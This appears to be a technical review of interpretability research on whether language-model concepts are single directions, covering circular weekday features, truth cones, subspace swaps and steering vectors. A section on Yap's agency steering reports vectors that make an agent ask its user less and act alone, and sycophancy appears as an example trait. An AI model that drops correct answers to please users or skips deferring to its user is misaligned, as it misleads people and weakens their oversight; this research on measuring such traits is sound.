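The day of the week is the best-known concept that no single direction can capture. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around one circle and the months around another. If the days were evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday would have a cosine of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday, even though all three steps mean "one day later". The seven steps would add up to zero, so their mean would give no direction for "one day later".

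Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place could be independent, so they would be reducible. The two coordinates of a day of the week on the circle are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible days.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers moved the activation for the day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore carries nearly all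 the information about the day that the model uses at that point. But the model may not do the arithmetic on the circle. Later work, cited in a 2026 study of the weekday circle, found that models can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without calculating on it.

That study, *Spokes, not a Ring* by Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), tested whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama-3.1-8B predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane changed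 the predicted hour by one to two hours.

When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved inwards from one of the days rather than along the circle towards the other. The days therefore behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They still need two dimensions, but this result is a reason to be cautious about cones, because describing a concept as a cone also makes a claim about every point between the cone's edges.

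Lee and colleagues note that circular features refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, but not the weak form, in which at least some features are. Truth might still be a single direction, so it has to be tested separately.

### Truth cones

The idea of a concept cone comes from earlier work on how models refuse harmful requests. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied it to simple factual statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals. They told each model to answer "Yes" if a statement was true and "No" if it was false, and ignored all other possible answers. They then used gradient descent to find perpendicular vectors that minimise a loss with three parts:

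L = λ₁L_add + λ₂L_ablate + λ₃L_retain

The λs here are weights that set the balance between the parts, not the coefficients of a cone. For a vector v, the parts are:

- L_add is the average of −log P(Yes) on false statements after adding v to the activations. It is small if adding v makes the model accept false statements.
- L_ablate is the average of −log(1 − P(Yes)) on true statements after ablating v. It is small if removing v makes the model reject true statements.
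- L_retain measures how much the intervention changes 30-token continuations of unrelated instructions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same.

The vectors therefore stand for "this statement is true" rather than for honesty, since adding one makes the model give a wrong answer.

Searches for a single direction worked best at 60% to 75% of the model's depth and at the last token, so Yu and colleagues looked for cones there. They built cones of one to five dimensions in five models and drew 64 random directions from each cone, using uniform coefficients as in the calculation above. They ablated each direction at every layer and token and measured the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The table gives the averages.

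| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Side effects were small. On 200 unrelated prompts, the average KL divergence was between 0.026 and 0.045 in the four models with reported figures, and the researchers rejected any cone with an edge whose KL divergence was above 0.1.

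Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger models have a truth cone of at least five dimensions, and that extra directions in smaller models begin to capture unrelated features. But activation vectors in larger models also have more entries, so the search has more directions in which to find vectors that work. For Qwen2.5-3B, four dimensions did much better than two, which suggests that the rate also depends on how well each search went.

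### Whether the cone encodes truth

The sampling results could have a simpler explanation, in which a single direction in the exact middle of a five-dimensional cone causes the whole effect. Each edge would have a cosine of only 0.45 with that direction, but most of the sampled directions would be close enough to it to remove most of the signal. Only about 0.4% of random combinations in five dimensions have a cosine above 0.95 with any edge, so a set of 64 usually contains none. A switching rate near 100% is therefore weak evidence about the edges, which distinguish a cone from a line.

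In Gemma-2-9B, the first edge had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference between true and false statements, depending on the size of the cone. The other edges had cosines of less than one hundred-millionth. Unrelated vectors in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, more than a million times larger, so the search almost certainly forced those edges to be perpendicular to the mean difference. This is a more serious problem, because Yu and colleagues take the cosines as confirmation that the mean difference captures just one facet of truth.

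True and false statements have the same average position along any edge that is perpendicular to the mean difference. So if Yu and colleagues computed the mean difference from the same activations they used for the edges, the theorem in *LEACE* implies that four of the five edges carry no linear information at that layer about whether a statement is true. Intervening on those four edges might still change the model's answer.

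Ablating a direction v can change the model's answer even if v carries no information about truth, because ablation sets the component along v to zero rather than to its usual value. If all statements have a component of about 5 along v, ablation shifts every activation by about −5 along v, which has the same effect as adding a steering vector. The search can find a v for which this shift pushes the model towards "No". Setting the component to its average instead of zero would avoid the problem.

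The loss also does not distinguish truth from a tendency to say "Yes". A vector that only made the model more likely to say "Yes" would satisfy L_add when added to false statements and L_ablate when removed from true ones. It would have to affect more than one token, because models that were free to use any word sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein". Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model whether each statement is false, so that the correct answer for a true statement becomes "No".

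Another possibility is that the model stores several copies of the truth value. If each edge held a full copy and later layers could use any of them, ablating one edge would not change the answer. The published switching rates cannot test this, because a direction near the middle of the cone overlaps with every edge, so ablating it removes much of every copy. Ablating each edge separately would be a better test. If the answer still changed, the edges would not be interchangeable copies. The answer might depend on all of them, or the ablation might just be pushing it towards "No".

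Yu and colleagues don't report a control with random directions, but other experiments suggest that random directions would have had little effect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B with the weights of a correctness probe. The model's error rate on TruthfulQA changed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of steering strength. It changed by 0.8 points with random directions and by 0.3 points with directions perpendicular to the probe.

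But a vector trained to change the answer should easily beat a random one. It would be more informative to repeat the search with two random groups of statements in place of the true and false ones. If that also produced a five-dimensional cone, the original cone would not be specific to truth. The search does not succeed for every concept. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment or toxicity, though for toxicity they had no working direction to start from.

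### Swapping parts of an activation

A more natural intervention uses the model's own activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers run the model on two inputs and replace the part of one run's activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the same part from the other run. They train the subspace so that this replacement changes the model's answer as intended.

Cho and colleagues argue that, of their three methods, only DAS can bound the number of dimensions a concept uses. Steering shows only that one direction has an effect, and erasing one direction can stop linear probes from reading a yes-or-no concept however many dimensions the model uses for it. They tried DAS with 1 to 32 dimensions in five models and got the best results with one to five.

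This shows that a few dimensions are enough, but the others may still play a part. In Qwen2-7B, AUROC fell from 0.916 with three dimensions to 0.894 with 32. A 32-dimensional subspace can include the best three dimensions plus others that make no difference, so AUROC probably fell because more dimensions are harder to fit with limited data.

DAS can also exaggerate a concept's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned part with the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and w the gradient of the log-odds of the intended answer, which describes how small changes in the activation affect the answer. For small changes, copying the whole activation has an effect of w · Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of

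(w · d)(d · Δ)

These effects add up to w · Δ over a full set of perpendicular directions. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign.

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ. If the cosine between w and Δ is c, its effect is (1 + c) / (2c) times that of the whole activation. For c = 0.2, the factor is 3, and the best direction has a cosine of 0.77 with both w and Δ. A search that optimizes for larger effects will therefore find a direction that differs from the change the model makes, even with plenty of data.

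In a movie-review example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with the usual objective moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole final activation did. Across six small models, the ratio for this task ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximizing the effect. In fourteen models, this brought the effect at the last layer close to that of the whole activation, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

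At c = 0, copying the whole activation has no effect to first order, but copying only the best direction still has one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described this case. A misleading vector combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but does not affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but does not normally vary. The vector is most effective when it mixes the two equally. Copying along it uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

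Such a copy creates an activation that the model would not produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They illustrate why with a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point in the disc with the second coordinate of another can produce a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Moving an activation off its natural distribution is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can activate pathways that the model does not normally use, and these may produce the answer the researcher expected.

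Yu and colleagues' loss has the same weakness as the usual DAS objective, because L_add and L_ablate reward larger effects. L_retain limits side effects on other tasks, but it does not require the vectors to match differences between true and false statements. Their experiments show that several perpendicular vectors can control the answer, but not that the model represents truth along all of them.

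### More than 800 vectors for writing code

The most extreme example is an informal experiment that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2024. The researcher started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The researcher then used gradient descent to find new vectors that led to similar activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, and they also worked on prompts that the search had not used.

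Other forum users suggested that each of these vectors might overlap slightly with one true direction for code. Any such overlap must be small on average, because the squared cosines between a fixed direction and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. For 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, so a typical cosine is at most 0.035. The vectors would have to be very long to push the activations far along the true direction. They were much longer than the original, about 20 compared with 7, and those that the researcher shortened to 7 no longer made the model write code.

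Averages of the coding vectors produced code when the researcher restored their length, as expected if the overlap explanation is right. Without that rescaling, the average of the first 20 produced no code, which at first seemed to be evidence against a shared direction. But the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√20 as long as each of them, or about 4.5 here, and even the individual vectors failed at length 7.

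The numbers are still hard to reconcile with a single direction. A vector of length 20 that has a cosine of 0.035 with the true direction moves the activation only 0.7 along it. If that is enough to make the model write code, then a vector of length 0.7 in exactly the true direction should work too. So should some random vectors. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector has a typical cosine of 0.022 with any fixed direction, so about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would move the activation at least 0.7 the right way.

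Another forum user found that different coding vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. This fits a different explanation, in which the layers in between turn many different inputs into similar outputs, and the search found such inputs because it was designed to. The two explanations could both be partly true.

The same limit is much looser for a cone with five perpendicular edges. The edges can each have a cosine as high as 0.45 with the same true direction, about 13 times the limit for 800 perpendicular vectors. A single direction could therefore easily explain why all five edges work, but it could explain why all 800 vectors work only if a very small push along it is enough.

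## Intervention experiments on steering vectors with similar effects

Two steering vectors can point in very different directions and still change a trait by about the same amount on average. The experiments so far support the claim that many directions make little difference to the score for one particular trait, although they do change the model's output. They do not support the stronger explanation that vectors can differ freely because most directions in activation space have no effect on the output.

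### The null-space argument

Let o(h) be the list of token scores that the model computes when the activation at some middle layer is h. Adding a small multiple of a steering vector v changes the scores by approximately

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of derivatives. It has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in the activation. If n is in the null space of J, then Jn = 0, and

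J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

So v plus any multiple of n has the same effect as v to first order. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that every steering vector is equivalent to infinitely many vectors in different directions.

A null space could explain any cosine, including a negative one. Suppose a vector r affects the output, and a vector n is in the null space, perpendicular to r and twice as long. Then r + n and r − n have the same effect, but their cosine is −0.6.

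The proof assumes that J has a nontrivial null space. In Qwen2.5-3B, J has about 150,000 rows and 2,048 columns, and a matrix with so many more rows than columns usually has only the zero vector in its null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on an effective rank, which ignores any direction whose effect is less than 1% of the strongest direction's effect. Moving along an ignored direction still changes the output slightly, and a large enough move could change it a lot.

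J also varies with the prompt. Equivalent vectors must give the same outputs for all prompts, so their difference must lie in the null space of J for every prompt.

At the last layer, for example, the final RMSNorm removes the length of the activation h, so moving h along its own direction doesn't change the output. For another prompt with activation h′, the direction with no effect is h′, and moving along h does change the output. No direction leaves the output unchanged for both prompts.

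The middle layers could have the same problem. Suppose the output responds to only 59 of 4,096 dimensions for each prompt, 59 being the effective rank that Venkatesh and Kurapath report for the middle layer of Llama. If these dimensions were unrelated from prompt to prompt, 70 prompts would be enough to leave no shared null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that only the shared null space matters, but they assume that the output responds to the same few dimensions for every prompt and do not measure the overlap.

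The argument also covers only evidence from a model's outputs, and a researcher who can read the activations has more. Adding n to a mean difference gives a vector that is no longer the mean difference, even if the output stays the same. So a null space could explain why two different vectors have the same effect, but not why two methods find different vectors.

### Adding random perpendicular vectors

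Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector as a mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt asked for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other asked for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. Classifiers scored the steered answers for the trait. To compare two vectors, they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

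The main test added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and measured the change in the trait score. The effect size d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen over ten random vectors per trait. With 100 answers per condition, sampling noise alone would give a typical d of about 0.11 if the answers were independent, so the random vectors had no detectable effect.

However, the random vectors had a length of 1, and the paper does not give the length of the steering vector, which was an unscaled mean difference. If that length was 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would give a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.995, so the test would have compared two nearly identical vectors.

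Longer random vectors would not have solved the problem, because the trait score is a single number. To first order, adding a vector v to the activation changes the score by g · v, where g is the score's gradient with respect to the activation. Suppose g is the only direction for formality. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of 0.016 with g. If the steering vector's cosine with g is 0.2, a random vector of the same length changes the formality score only 8% as much. Random vectors would therefore have little effect even on a trait with one direction, so the test cannot distinguish such a trait from one with many.

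A larger version of the test, with 50 random directions per trait, has the same weakness. Its results were also less uniform. The average d was above 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, and reached 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen.

### Changes in the token scores

An appendix reports direct measurements of the token scores, this time with perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. The formality vector moved Qwen's scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector to it moved them by another 40.9. Across the five traits, the perpendicular vectors moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, so they were clearly not in the null space. Part of this movement may have been an equal shift in every token's score, which changes no probabilities, but the measurements don't separate that out.

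Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data differently, as evidence that perpendicular changes are less disruptive than random ones. They divide the effect of adding the perpendicular vector by the difference between the scores under the steering vector and under an unrelated random vector of equal length, and get ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. But adding the perpendicular vector is a change of one vector length, while replacing the steering vector with a random one is a change of about √2 lengths. If all directions had equally strong effects, the ratio would therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower because its steering vectors had stronger effects than random vectors did.

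They also offer a second explanation, which compares the steering vector to a steady wind and the perpendicular vector to turbulence: the perpendicular vector changes the output incoherently, without favouring the trait. This explanation fits the data much better. Accepting it also means giving up the claim that the vectors are equivalent, because outputs that differ in many ways can still have the same formality score.

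The evidence for a large null space comes from activations rather than from J. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. The covariance of 200 activations has a rank of at most 199, so this method would count at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90% of Qwen's 2,048 as unused, regardless of how the model used them. But a direction can have a strong effect even if activations hardly vary along it, as dormant directions do in subspace swaps. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether this null space coincides with that of J.

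The reported fractions also don't match the formula given for them, (d − rank) / d. For an early layer of Llama, with d = 4,096 and a rank of 57, the formula gives 0.986, but the paper reports 0.943. For Qwen, with d = 2,048 and a rank of 139, it gives 0.932, but the paper reports 0.861. The formula gives the reported figures if d is 1,000. The corrected unused shares are larger, but they still describe activations.

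### Mean differences and principal components

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with both the mean difference and the principal component for each trait, the pairs mentioned earlier whose cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. In these experiments, d was at most about 0.25 in either direction. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, d was 0.19. They conclude that two nearly opposite vectors had equivalent effects.

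Since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, a cosine of −0.54 could equally have been +0.54. Researchers usually choose the sign from labelled examples, which would normally make the cosine with the mean difference positive. Three of the ten cosines here were negative, so the researchers cannot have chosen the signs this way. If they had, the cosines would have ranged from 0.08 to 0.54.

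The components' signs are arbitrary, which makes their similar scores suspicious. If a component steers well in one direction, reversing it should steer the model the other way, at least while the linear approximation holds. About half of the ten components should therefore have moved the trait in the wrong direction, but all of them scored close to the mean-difference vector. The simplest explanation is that neither the components nor the mean-difference vector had much effect.

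The token scores support the same conclusion. A distance of 43.7 over Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens corresponds to a typical change of 0.11 per token, which multiplies a token's odds by about 1.12. A few important tokens could have changed much more, but showing that two vectors steer equally well requires first showing that each one steers. Comparing the principal component with no steering, and with its own reverse, would settle whether it does.

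The last experiment repeated the perpendicular-vector test on new topics and genres. On the original kind of prompt, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 in the main test. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the larger values to greater variance in the classifier scores, but greater variance would normally make d smaller, because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation.

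### Vectors from different prompt types

Better evidence that different vectors can steer equally well comes from *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) and Braun's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The experiments used one method, the mean difference, and varied only the prompts. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the data were 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes.

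Each prompt included one or more of an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in, which gave seven types. A prompt with none of these was excluded because it would be the same for both classes. For a given behaviour, vectors from different types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Vectors computed from different samples of the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99, so noise does not explain the low values.

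Some of the differences arise because the researchers recorded activations at different positions. With a filled-in answer, they recorded the activation at the answer itself, where the model is predicting what comes next. Otherwise, they recorded it just before the answer, where the model is predicting the answer. The three types that combined a filled-in answer with an instruction, examples or both had cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with one another.

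The researchers measured steering as the score of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. On average, all seven types of vector raised this difference, and no type was clearly best. On the six most steerable datasets, the average increase was between 2.12 and 3.15, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23.

The vectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, and correlations between the effects of two prompt types across datasets were often above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations varied much more, and some were negative, especially for vectors from prompts with only the five examples. Vectors that differ only by a null-space component would have the same effect on every question. Random sampling cannot explain the disagreement, because the researchers read the token scores directly instead of sampling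 answers.

The gradient explains how vectors can agree on average but not on individual questions. The effect of v on question x is approximately g(x) · v, so the average effect is

ḡ · v

where ḡ is the average gradient. Two vectors have the same average effect if the difference between them is perpendicular to ḡ. That leaves 4,095 of Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions free. The difference can still have a large dot product with the gradient for any single question, positive for some and negative for others. Similar average performance is therefore a weak form of equivalence, and it requires no null space.

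The thesis interprets the vectors as different linear approximations to one nonlinear representation of the behaviour. That is possible, but the correlations across datasets may also arise because the model is undecided between the two answers on some datasets, so that many different vectors could change its answer. Comparing the vectors with random ones on each dataset would help separate these explanations.

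Steering was also unreliable for every prompt type, having the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%, where 50% is no better than chance.

Steering worked better on datasets where the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. On the most steerable datasets, the differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector, which is their mean. If the differences are all about the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5. On the least steerable datasets, they were on average more than 4 times as long as the steering vector, which implies an average cosine below 0.25 under the same assumption.

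However, closer agreement between pairs does not always make a vector more reliable. Prompts with instructions and no filled-in answer gave by far the most consistent differences, and ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, but these vectors were no more reliable. One likely reason is that every pair for a behaviour contained the same two contrasting instructions, so the differences could agree because they all included the wording of those instructions.

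### Similar effects later in the network

Two different vectors can also have similar effects because later layers process them in the same way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied steering vectors for refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests. They used a mean difference and two kinds of trained vector, all at the same layer. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

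For each vector, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries most of the vector's effect. In the two models they compared, the circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90%. Two random circuits that each contained a tenth of the connections would overlap by only about 10%. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random sets of connections twice as large carried less than 10% of it.

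This overlap is evidence that the vectors act through the same mechanism, which similar scores alone can't show. A shared mechanism does not require a null space, since the same components can read different parts of the activation. Cheng and colleagues also found that most entries of each vector contribute little to its effect, and that the methods agree on some of the entries that matter. The ordinary cosine similarity includes every entry, so the ones that contribute little can lower it. A useful control would be a vector for an unrelated trait. If its circuit overlapped as much, the shared connections might be ones that any steering vector uses.

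*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a similar convergence between vectors added at different layers. The researchers trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its reasoning, and most of the vectors performed about equally well. They measured how each vector shifted the average activation at the final layer. The shifts had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, except the shift from the vector added at the last layer, which had a cosine of about 0.21 with the rest. But the effect of an early vector at a later layer did not simply match the vector trained there. The researchers conclude that the vectors produce similar shifts through different mechanisms.

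When methods steer at every layer, their vectors can have low cosine similarity at each layer but add up to the same shift. Suppose one method adds (1, 1) at the first layer and (1, −1) at the second, while another adds the same two vectors in the opposite order. If the layers pass the vectors on unchanged, both methods shift the activation by (2, 0) in total, although their vectors are perpendicular at each layer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a pattern like this for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Methods that steered all layers learned vectors with low cosine similarity, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those produced by prompting the model. Methods that steered a single layer learned more similar vectors. When steering covers several layers, comparing the resulting activations is more informative than comparing the vectors added at each layer.

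### Five traits and one pattern of agency

In the studies above, different vectors for one trait had similar effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) reports similar effects from vectors for five supposedly different traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference to the user. Yap trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and converted the probe weights into steering vectors for Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086.

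Yap tested the vectors in 50 scenarios in which the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. All five vectors made the model ask less often, and Yap concludes that they mainly shift the same tendency to act alone rather than defer to the user. The table gives Cohen's d relative to the unsteered model, with every vector scaled to twice its original length.

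| Vector | Layer | Autonomy score | Tool calls other than asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 21 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 23 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 21 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 15 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The low cosines are less informative than they appear because most of the vectors come from different layers. Layers share the residual stream's coordinates, but each layer can represent the same trait in a different direction. Only the vectors for tool use and risk calibration come from the same layer, and their cosine was −0.065.

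The autonomy score is also a poor measure of agency, because the model counts as autonomous in any scenario where it doesn't ask the user, even if it does nothing. When Yap added the autonomy vector multiplied by five, the model stopped making tool calls, which would count as perfect autonomy. The deference score is the exact opposite of the autonomy score, so it adds no separate evidence.

This probably explains the two largest effects in the table. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration raised the autonomy score by 1.29, but they mainly stopped the model from asking and did little to increase other tool calls. Any vector that disrupts the model enough might also stop it from asking, and none of the 35 steered conditions used a random vector for comparison.

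The evidence for a shared pattern is stronger for the other three vectors, which made the model both ask less and do more. However, the deference vector reduced deference when it should have increased it. The three vectors also led to different actions. In the best condition for each, 48% of tool calls under the autonomy vector ran code, while 88% under the tool-use vector and 63% under the deference vector were web searches. Yap treats these differences as secondary, but whether the vectors have the same effect depends on whether one measures how often the model asks or what it does instead.

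### Why the same vector works on some prompts and not others

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation of why the effect of steering varies between prompts. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but let the directions overlap, as some must if there are more concepts than dimensions.

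Take a prompt with activation r, and let r* be the activation for a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The difference between them is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

r* − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is its contribution. Gao and colleagues call the line along r* − r the axis for this prompt. Each concept's contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts sum to zero.

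A steering vector averaged over other prompts rarely lies exactly along this axis. Gao and colleagues describe its deviation by its position in a plane perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept, and the other from the main variation among the remaining concepts. In some sectors of the plane, the deviation favours the target concept, which then appears at a low steering strength. In other sectors, competing concepts dominate, and the target concept appears only at a higher strength or not at all.

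They also argue that the axis does not determine the favourable sectors. Suppose the target concept has direction (1, 1), and two others have directions (1, −1) and (1, 0). The difference (2, 0) could be the target plus the second concept, or half a unit of each plus one unit of the third. Both combinations give the same axis, but the target contributes one unit to the first and half a unit to the second. Two prompts with the same axis could therefore respond to the same steering vector in opposite ways.

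In this picture, two effective steering vectors can also have a low cosine with each other. If each has a cosine of 0.5 with the axis, their cosine with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, depending on how they deviate from the axis. Both push equally far along it, but they may work well on different prompts.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B. In one experiment, they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis. The target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer, so the perpendicular part affects the output. The experiment does not show that the effect depends on sectors, because shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector.

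They looked for sectors by optimising 20 vectors of increasing length for each prompt and running PCA on them. They used the first principal component as the axis and the next two as the plane. The three components explained 95% of the variance, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis. All 20 vectors started as multiples of the same difference vector, so they would lie close to a line even if the hypothesis were false.

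They then measured the loss at many points around the axis. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the target text. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around it. For random directions, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The optimised directions clearly matter more than random ones, but with them the loss varied only about a twelfth as much around the axis as along it.

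Sectors would also appear under a much simpler model, in which the loss falls steadily along a single direction g. Moving in a circle around any axis not parallel to g would then make the loss fall on one side and rise on the other. Random planes would show a weaker pattern because g has a smaller component in them. The control therefore rules out a flat loss, but it doesn't rule out a single direction that differs somewhat from the estimated axis.

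Gao and colleagues also tested whether pairs of prompts for the same concept with similar difference vectors needed similar steering strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was −0.034, effectively zero. This would be expected if the axis does not reveal the favourable sectors, but a noisy measure of when the concept appears would give the same result. They describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework rather than a directly verifiable claim.

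The prompt-dependent gradient, g(x), explains much of the same variation with fewer assumptions. A fixed vector v helps when g(x) · v is positive and hurts when it is negative, so it can work on average and still fail on a third of prompts. The cylindrical hypothesis adds that the gradient varies because prompts differ in their mix of overlapping concepts. Testing this explanation would require measuring the mix independently of the steering results.

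## Whether low cosine counts against a trait

A low cosine between two directions can count against the claim that a model encodes a trait along one direction. It counts against the model having the trait only if having the trait requires such a direction. Psychologists and philosophers of science faced a similar question about human traits, and their tests for whether two methods measure the same thing also work for directions in a language model.

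### Four claims about a trait

The claim that a model has a trait such as sycophancy can mean any of four things:

- The model behaves as if it had the trait. For example, it often drops a correct answer when the user disagrees.
- Its activations carry linear information about the trait, so a linear probe can tell sycophantic answers from honest ones.
- One direction encodes the trait wherever it occurs.
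- That direction causes the behaviour.

Any of these claims can be true of a model when the ones below it are false. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) draws similar distinctions. In Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. None of Yetman's conditions requires the internal state to be a single direction.

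Researchers establish that a model shows a behaviour by observing its outputs, so no cosine between internal vectors can disprove that. A low cosine also cannot disprove that information about the trait can be read out linearly. If two perpendicular probes both have an AUROC of 0.9 on new examples, each is evidence that the information is there.

A low cosine can refute only the claim that a single direction encodes the trait, and only under certain assumptions. Both methods must look for the same kind of vector, because a filter and a pattern for one concept can be nearly perpendicular. They must also use the same layer, the same definition of the trait and an inner product that suits the vectors, and their estimates must be reliable. If these conditions hold, two clearly different vectors cannot both be the trait's only direction.

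Testing the causal claim requires an intervention. A low cosine with an effective steering vector is weak evidence that another vector steers less well. Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern within their families of directions, but vectors from different kinds of prompts can have low cosines and similar average effects.

### Correcting for noise

Before interpreting a low cosine, one can calculate how high it could have been. Suppose two methods aim at the same direction u, of length 1, and each adds its own random error:

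a = u + e and b = u + f

In thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to u and to each other. The dot product of a and b is then about 1, and their lengths are √(1 + ‖e‖²) and √(1 + ‖f‖²). Repeating the first method on fresh data gives two estimates whose cosine is about r₁ = 1 / (1 + ‖e‖²). The second method's agreement with itself is r₂ = 1 / (1 + ‖f‖²). So the cosine between the two methods should be about

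cos(a, b) ≈ √(r₁r₂)

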